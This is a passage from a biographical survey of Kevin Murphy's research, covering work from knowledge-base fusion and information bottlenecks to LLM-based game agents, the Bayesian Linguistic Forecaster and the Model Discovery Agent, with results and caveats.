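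Across the whole collection, the prior raised the number of facts with a probability of at least 0.9 from about 100 million to about 271 million. About a third of the 271 million were not yet in Freebase. DeepDive, the nearest comparable automatic system, had about 7 million facts. Collections that relied on human editors and structured sources were still larger. Freebase, for example, had 637 million facts.

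### How good were the probabilities?

To check calibration, Dong and colleagues grouped triples by predicted probability and counted how many in each group were true. About 90% of the triples given a probability of 0.9 were true. Because a billion triples are too many to check by hand, they used Freebase to label them. They counted a triple as true if Freebase contained it, and as false if Freebase had only other values for the same subject and relation. If Freebase had no value for that subject and relation, they left the triple out.

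This rule makes mistakes. Freebase often lists only about five actors for a film, so a correct sixth actor would count as false. To see how much this mattered, human raters researched a test set of 10,000 triples covering ten relations. The AUC scores on that set were:

| Source of the labels | Prior alone | Extractors alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase rule | 0.943 | 0.872 | 0.959 |
| Human raters | 0.843 | 0.852 | 0.869 |

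Dong and colleagues concluded that performance on human labels was not much lower, which indirectly justified the Freebase rule. The combined system scored best on both sets of labels, but adding the prior to the extractors raised the score by 0.087 under the Freebase rule and by only 0.017 under the human labels. This is probably because the prior learns from Freebase, so it also learns which true facts Freebase tends to omit, which raises its score under the Freebase rule. AUC measures only the ranking of triples, so this check also does not show whether a human rater would have accepted 90% of the facts given a probability of 0.9.

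The system also treated every fact as independent, so the probabilities of a person's possible birthplaces could add up to more than one, even though a person has only one place of birth. The team tried to cap the total at one, but this did not work very well because some answers overlap. For Obama, both Honolulu and Hawaii are correct. Copied text was another problem, because the same error repeated on many pages could be counted as independent evidence. As a simple remedy, the team counted each web domain only once.

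Murphy was third of eight authors on a follow-up, *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich et al., 2015), which scored 119 million web pages by the accuracy of their facts. It used a graphical model to separate a page's own errors from errors made in extraction. In a hand check of 100 high-scoring websites, 85 proved trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 ranked high by PageRank, Google's measure based on links. The idea of ranking sites by truth instead of popularity drew wide press coverage, and in his publication list Murphy names *New Scientist*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News among the outlets.

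### Computer vision and forecasting

Murphy's vision papers at Google include DeepLab, which labels every pixel of an image by combining a neural network with a graphical model. He was fourth of five authors on that paper. He was also last of eleven authors on a comparison of the speed and accuracy of object detectors, and fifth of nine on "Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs", which won the best paper award at the 2014 European Conference on Computer Vision.

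A 2020 paper, "The Garden of Forking Paths", returned to the problem of the bird that may swerve left or right. Murphy was the third of its five authors. They wanted to predict several possible paths for a person walking through a scene, but a real video shows only the path the person took. A forecast that gave equal weight to left and right would look half wrong whichever way the person went. So the team rebuilt real scenes in a 3D simulator and had human annotators continue them towards different goals, which gave each beginning several recorded endings. According to the abstract on Murphy's Google Research page, their model gave the best results on this dataset and on real videos with a single ending.

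### The deep variational information bottleneck

Murphy's projects now relied heavily on neural networks, which raised the question of where in a network to represent uncertainty. A distribution over millions of weights is very hard to compute. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) instead put the uncertainty in the network's internal description of each input. Murphy was the last of four authors on the paper, which appeared at a conference in 2017.

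In an ordinary network, an image $x$ produces a fixed list of numbers inside the network, from which the last layers predict the label $y$. Here the image produces a Gaussian distribution, and the network draws a random code $z$ from it. A good code should retain what matters for the label and discard the rest of the image. Naftali Tishby and colleagues had expressed this aim in 1999 as maximising

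$$I(Z, Y) - \beta\, I(Z, X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average amount that one variable reveals about another. The belief state in Murphy's early work was a similar kind of summary.

Mutual information is usually too hard to compute for images. The paper replaces the two intractable distributions with approximations: a decoder $q(y \mid z)$, which predicts the label from the code, and a fixed standard Gaussian $r(z)$, which stands in for the overall distribution of codes. Each replacement can only lower the value of the objective, so what remains is a lower bound on the original (apart from a constant), and raising the bound is safe. In practice, the program minimises the average over the training examples of

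$$E_{z \sim p(z \mid x_n)}\big[-\log q(y_n \mid z)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z \mid x_n)\,\|\,r(z)\big]$$

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the code's distribution for this image differs from the standard Gaussian. For a single-number code with a distribution centred on 2, the divergence is 5.5 bits if the standard deviation is 0.1 and 2.9 bits if it is 1. Greater precision therefore increases the second term, which is worthwhile only where it improves the prediction.

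The parameter $\beta$ controls how heavily the network is penalized for the information its codes keep about the input. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the network makes its codes almost exact and overfits much as an ordinary network would. If it is too high, the codes lose information needed for the task. In tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the error rate rose sharply once $\beta$ passed about 0.01. At that point the codes carried less than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits about each image, too little to distinguish ten digits. The best results came with $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.01, where the codes carried roughly 10 to 100 bits.

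With $\beta = 0.001$, the error rate on the 10,000 test images was 1.13%, against 1.38% for an ordinary network, a difference of 25 mistakes. The best earlier method that Alemi and colleagues compared had reached 1.17%, and they noted that their results were not state of the art. They also reported better resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. They attributed this to the noisy code, which makes small changes to the image harder to transmit.

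The experiment also compared predictions from one random code with predictions averaged over a dozen, which takes more account of uncertainty. Averaging helped at intermediate values of $\beta$ but made little difference where the network performed best. For accuracy on this easy task, the noise was therefore useful mainly during training.

### Learning risk scores for COVID-19

Murphy was the first author of a 2021 paper, written with Abhishek Kumar and Stelios Serghiou, on contact tracing apps such as the one from Google and Apple. These apps must estimate the risk that an encounter led to infection, and then decide whether to notify the user. Public health authorities had to set the risk score's many parameters themselves. Murphy and his co-authors showed how to learn them from records of exposures and later infections.

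The learned scores outperformed a strong hand-designed one and could adapt when a new variant changed the risks. The experiments used only simulated data, which made it possible to vary one difficulty at a time. The parameters became harder to estimate when the app missed more infections or the assumed model of infection was wrong. Real records would probably have both problems, so the results show that the approach is feasible but not how well it would have worked in the pandemic.

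### Reliability: Uncertainty Baselines and Plex

By 2021, many groups had proposed ways to add uncertainty estimates to neural networks, and comparing these methods fairly required common tests. Uncertainty Baselines, presented that year at a workshop on Bayesian deep learning, is a set of benchmarks for uncertainty and robustness. Murphy was nineteenth of its 24 authors, with Zachary Nado first and Dustin Tran last.

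Such tests need to measure more than accuracy. Suppose two programs each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, but one always gives its answer a probability of 99% and the other always gives 90%. The average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct answer, is 0.47 for the first program and 0.33 for the second. Lower is better, so the calibrated program scores better although the two are equally accurate. Distribution shift can make even a well-calibrated program misleading, for example if its accuracy falls to 60% on photographs from a new camera while its stated confidence stays at 90%.

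*Plex* (2022) took a broader view. Tran was again the first author, and Murphy was one of about two dozen. After Tran, the names run roughly alphabetically by first name, so Murphy's place in the middle is no guide to his contribution. The paper calls a model reliable if it predicts well and also performs consistently across many tasks that involve decisions. The abstract on Murphy's Google page groups these tasks under three headings:

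- **Uncertainty.** In selective prediction, a model answers only when it is confident enough and leaves the other cases to someone else. In open set recognition, it has to notice that an input belongs to none of the categories it knows.
- **Robust generalisation.** The tests measure accuracy and scores like the one above, both on data similar to the training data and on data that differ from them.
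- **Adaptation.** A model has to learn from a handful of examples, or choose which examples would be most useful to have labelled.

The workshop version covered 11 types of task on 36 datasets of images and text. It introduced two systems, ViT-Plex for images and T5-Plex for language. Each extends a large pretrained model, one already trained on a very large general dataset, to improve reliability. Researchers had previously designed and tuned a separate model for each kind of reliability task. A single Plex model could handle many of them, and it greatly improved on the best previous results across the tasks.

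Plex combined pretraining with added uncertainty methods. The team also found that results depended on model size and on the amount of pretraining data, which they increased to as many as 4 billion examples. This complicated the case for specialised uncertainty methods, because a larger model trained on more data could provide part of what researchers had sought from better inference. Work on such methods continued, and in 2025 Murphy and three co-authors published a new Bayesian method for training neural networks on data that arrive over time.

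## Google DeepMind and agents that keep track of uncertainty, 2023 to 2026

According to a copy of his University of British Columbia (UBC) biography saved in December 2025, Murphy was a Principal Research Scientist / Director at Google DeepMind, where he managed 28 researchers and engineers. The team worked on generative models, reinforcement learning, robotics, Bayesian inference and other topics. He was also an adjunct professor at UBC, according to a copy of his home page there saved in January 2026.

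*AutoHarness*, by Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), still lists Murphy at Google DeepMind. The paper is dated 5 March, and he is the last of its six authors. ICLR's page for a workshop talk he gave that April, *Invited Talk # 8 Kevin Murphy (Google DeepMind)* (2026), also lists him there. Two papers he wrote alone in 2026, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* and *Model Discovery Agent*, list only UBC as his affiliation. This is not evidence that he had left Google, since he held both positions and may have done this work under the UBC one.

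Murphy's publications from 2023 to 2025 include a paper on Muse, a system that generates images from text, and more work on Bayesian training of neural networks. In 2024 he wrote an overview of reinforcement learning, which he had left out of his 2012 textbook. In August 2025 he gave a talk called "From Generative AI to Agentic AI", which he lists in *Some recent talks by Kevin Murphy*. His next papers made a similar shift, to agents built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text and used to answer questions, write code or act through tools.

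### Code World Models

An LLM can play a board game if you ask it for one move at a time, but it often picks illegal moves and seldom looks far ahead. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues instead had the LLM write a simulator of the game. The simulator is a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to an action. Murphy was the last of the paper's 16 authors.

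The LLM gets the rules in plain English and records of five games played at random. It writes the simulator in Python, and each recorded move becomes a test of that code. When a test fails, the LLM gets the error message and tries again. Before each move, a standard algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, uses the finished simulator to try out 1,000 possible continuations.

In card games the agent also needs a belief state, because it cannot see the other players' cards. Computing one exactly can take exponential time, so the LLM writes a second program that guesses a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. A guess passes the test if replaying it reproduces everything the player has seen and done. The test shows only that the guessed history is possible, not that the program produces likely histories more often than unlikely ones. In poker, the program could pass while giving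 the opponent strong and weak hands in any proportion. A particle filter is stricter, because it weights its guesses by how well they explain the observations. Lehrach and colleagues argued that knowing which states are possible is already very informative in games, where the observations rule out nearly all states.

The agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. The team had invented four of the ten so that they could not have been in the LLM's training data. In the five games without hidden information, the agent played about as well as the same search algorithm running on the game's real code. Its success at gin rummy is doubtful. After 500 LLM calls, the simulator still got more than a fifth of the test moves wrong, and Lehrach and colleagues attributed the agent's good results to Gemini being a very weak player of that game.

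Tests based on random games can also miss rules that matter. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes world models that predict random play accurately but still lead to bad play. For example, a chess simulator that handled en passant captures wrongly could pass every test from five random games, then give wrong results in a position where such a capture decides the game. The paper also describes a replication on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, in which the agent with a simulator again beat the LLM playing directly.

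In *AutoHarness*, part of the same team asked the LLM for less code, only a checker for legal moves. The LLM still picks each move. Illegal moves had caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition. With the learned checkers, every move in the test runs across 145 text games was legal. In a sample of 16 two-player games, Flash with its checkers won 56% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%.

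### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

In April 2026 Murphy applied belief states to yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether a certain person will be president of a country on a given date. His program, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), runs an LLM in a loop. In each round the LLM reads the history and returns an updated belief state and the next action. The belief state is a short structured text with a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The action is usually a web search or a query to a data source, such as a table of stock prices. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the history. It submits a probability after at most ten rounds.

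Different searches can lead the same LLM to quite different answers, so the program runs five times and averages the results. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, which it did not. The five runs gave an average probability of 57%, but one run ended at 28% because the LLM had inferred that the site used static map images, which take a long time to update.

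For squared error, averaging the runs' forecasts is never worse than picking one run at random, because the runs' average error equals the error of their mean plus their variance. Here the mean forecast has a squared error of 0.32, while the five separate forecasts have an average squared error of about 0.36. The best run had an error of only 0.08, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

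Murphy measured accuracy with the Brier Index. The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The index is

$$100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{mean Brier score}}\right)$$

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to something that happens and 40% to something that does not. The Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.16. Their mean is 0.10, which has a square root of about 0.316, so the index is 100 × (1 − 0.316), or about 68. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100.

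The test used 400 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, counting a question twice if it appeared on both forecast dates in autumn 2025. Half came from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites. The other half asked whether a quantity such as a stock price would rise above its current value. BLF and the systems it competed with received the current market price for the market questions. The baseline without an LLM repeated that price, and for the other questions it used the historical frequency of a yes.

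| | Market questions | Data questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Cassi | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| Baseline without an LLM | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |

Murphy compared the systems on the same questions, because differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores. BLF's overall leads over the baseline and over Cassi, a commercial system near the top of the leaderboard that April, were statistically significant. Grok 4.20 had submitted forecasts for only one of the two dates. It scored 70.5 on that date and BLF scored 71.9, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.51). BLF's lead over the baseline on market questions was not significant either. The test therefore gives firm evidence that BLF's forecasts were better than historical frequencies, but not that they were better than the markets' forecasts.

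The questions were also about past events, so a search could reveal the answer. The program filtered results by date and used a second LLM to screen them. A later audit found that 1.5% of the remaining results contained information from after the forecast date.

### How much the belief state helped

To measure the effect of the belief state, Murphy ran the same loop without it, leaving the LLM only the growing record of its searches. The belief state raised the overall index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro (95% interval about 2 to 4) and by 2.0 points with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4 there was no measurable gain, and the estimate was slightly negative, which Murphy could not explain. On market questions, the five runs agreed much more closely when the two Gemini models kept a belief state, but this did not happen with GPT-5.4. The structured summary may have made the Gemini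 models' answers more consistent. It may also have led to better search queries, which this experiment could not test.

Murphy also used BLF to test an idea from his thesis, that a program with a good enough belief state can discard its old observations. In each round, the LLM received only its latest belief state and latest search result. On the 92 questions where every run finished, this version scored 75.1, against 72.7 with the full history. The interval for the difference just includes zero, so discarding the history may not have helped, but it did no detectable harm. This is encouraging because the belief state is a summary with no mathematical guarantee.

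Murphy's claims for the system became more modest over time. In the abstract of the first version, titled *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, he reported that BLF beat all the top public methods and that all three of its components contributed. The components were the belief state, a way of pulling the averaged forecast towards 50% when the runs disagreed, and a calibration step. In the revised paper, BLF did best with no pull towards 50%, and calibration gave no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new title leaves out "Bayesian", and Murphy now calls the update "Bayesian-inspired".

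### Trying Bayes' rule itself

The change of wording reflects how BLF works. The LLM reads the evidence and writes a new probability, which need not obey Bayes' rule. In a 2026 position paper, Theodore Papamarkou and colleagues, including Murphy's former collaborator Emtiyaz Khan, had argued that the control of AI agents should be consistent with Bayesian principles. Murphy therefore also built a version that calculates the update.

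For each search result, an LLM rates from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the answer were going to be yes, and separately if it were going to be no. If these ratings are $r_t(1)$ and $r_t(0)$, the program updates the log-odds by

$$\log\frac{b_T}{1-b_T} = \log\frac{b_0}{1-b_0} + \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{r_t(1)+0.5}{r_t(0)+0.5}$$

where $b_0$ is the starting probability and $b_T$ the final one. With $\alpha = 1$ this has the form of Bayes' rule for independent pieces of evidence. Suppose five search results each get ratings of 8 and 4. They would move a forecast from 50% to 96%, even if all five repeated the same news story. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this double counting, and with $\alpha = 0.35$ the forecast rises only to 75%.

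Murphy replayed the same evidence from 80 questions through every method. The best calculated version scored 65.7, the LLM's own update 70.4, and the starting probabilities alone 63.1. Murphy had chosen the best $\alpha$ for each calculated version on these same 80 questions, which should have raised their scores. For one version the best $\alpha$ was zero, so it scored highest when it didn't use the evidence.

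This is awkward for Murphy, who has argued since his first textbook that probability theory is the best way to build machines that learn from data. But Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each answer, and a rating from 0 to 10 is a crude substitute. The experiment suggests the LLM is better at judging a body of evidence as a whole, including how far its parts repeat one another, than at supplying the separate numbers the rule requires. Murphy kept the parts of his approach that still worked in this setting, namely an explicit probability, a running summary of the evidence and a score that penalizes false confidence, but he stopped calculating the update, at least where the evidence is ordinary text.

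### The Model Discovery Agent

In August 2026 Murphy presented the Model Discovery Agent (MDA), which tries to find the law behind an unknown system from as few experiments as possible. The LLM only proposes candidate laws, and Bayesian inference weighs them against the evidence. Bayesian inference can do this because the evidence in science is often a measurement, and a candidate equation gives a definite probability for it.

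In the chemistry version, the program fits each law's parameters to the data and then weights the laws by

$$p(m \mid D) \propto \hat{L}_m \, N^{-k_m/2}$$

where $\hat{L}_m$ is the probability of the data under law $m$ with its best parameters, $k_m$ is the number of parameters and $N$ the number of measurements. The penalty is the same one that Friedman, Murphy and Russell had used for network links in 1998. With 25 measurements, an extra parameter divides a law's weight by five, so it has to make the data at least five times as probable to be worth having.

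Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the laws already in the pool. If even the best of them predicts badly, the program prompts the LLM for new ones and includes the data and, where available, the current laws and their errors in the prompt.

The program then looks for the experiment expected to best distinguish the candidates, in practice the one where their predictions disagree most. In an invented example, a reaction rate might depend on a concentration $C$ as either $2C/(1+C)$ or $\sqrt{C}$. At $C = 1$ both laws predict a rate of 1, so a measurement there could not distinguish them. At $C = 100$ the first predicts about 2 and the second 10, so one measurement would probably be enough. MDA chooses its own experiments, whereas Eaton and Murphy had worked with experiments that biologists had already done.

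The chemistry benchmark has 57 simulated worlds, each with a hidden law for the rate of an enzyme reaction. The agent can set seven inputs: four concentrations, the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the acidity. MDA started with three measurements and chose 22 more. Its pool began with nine standard laws and up to 12 suggested by the LLM. It passed a world if its error on new experiments was below 0.05 on a logarithmic scale.

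One of MDA's successes was finding the Michaelis–Menten law, the textbook equation for the rate of enzyme reactions, in which the rate levels off as the concentration of the substrate (the substance the enzyme acts on) rises. After 15 experiments, MDA had the right equation, with an error below the 0.05 threshold. This was an easy case, since the equation may well have been in the pool from the start, and LLM-AutoSciLab, the main rival system, also passed. A harder world added an inhibitor and an effect of temperature. There, MDA found the true law plus some unnecessary factors, with an error of 0.033. LLM-AutoSciLab fitted a product of powers that included temperature to the power 25.8, with an error of 0.750.

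MDA failed on a world with fractal kinetics, where the rate grows as a power of the concentration and never levels off. It chose an equation that does level off and had an error of 0.115. The rival tends to fit products of powers, which suited this world well, and it passed with an error of 0.018. Experiments chosen to separate the laws in the pool are of limited use when the pool lacks the right law, and MDA had not yet found that law after 15 experiments.

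Across the benchmark, MDA reached a given accuracy with substantially fewer experiments than the other methods. One of those methods gave an LLM the same measurements and asked it to predict new rates directly, so MDA's advantage did not come only from choosing better experiments. The comparison leaves out about a third of the 171 runs because the competing method could not be evaluated at every stage in them.

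Murphy also tested MDA on simulated diabetes patients and simulated neurons. The neurons behave partly at random, so he used a particle filter to compute how probable each recording was under each candidate model. In one neuron world, the version with randomness and a particle filter had a normalised error of 0.38 on new stimuli, compared with 7.41 for a version that treated the neuron as deterministic. Keeping a whole distribution over a hidden state, as he had advocated in his thesis, made a large difference there. All these worlds were simulated, so the results do not show how well MDA would work in a real laboratory, where measurements may go wrong in ways that no candidate model allows for.

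### Public statements on AI risk

Murphy does not appear to have made any public statement on AI risk, alignment or regulation, though his doctoral supervisor, Stuart Russell, has written a good deal about the dangers of AI. Murphy's closest comment is a sentence in the forecasting paper, which notes that forecasting systems can have sensitive uses, including in geopolitics, and recommends "caution and human oversight". In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Murphy and colleagues wrote that in future work they would like to train the LLM on the agents it had built, so that the whole system becomes "recursively self-improving". They did not discuss the risks of this in that passage.
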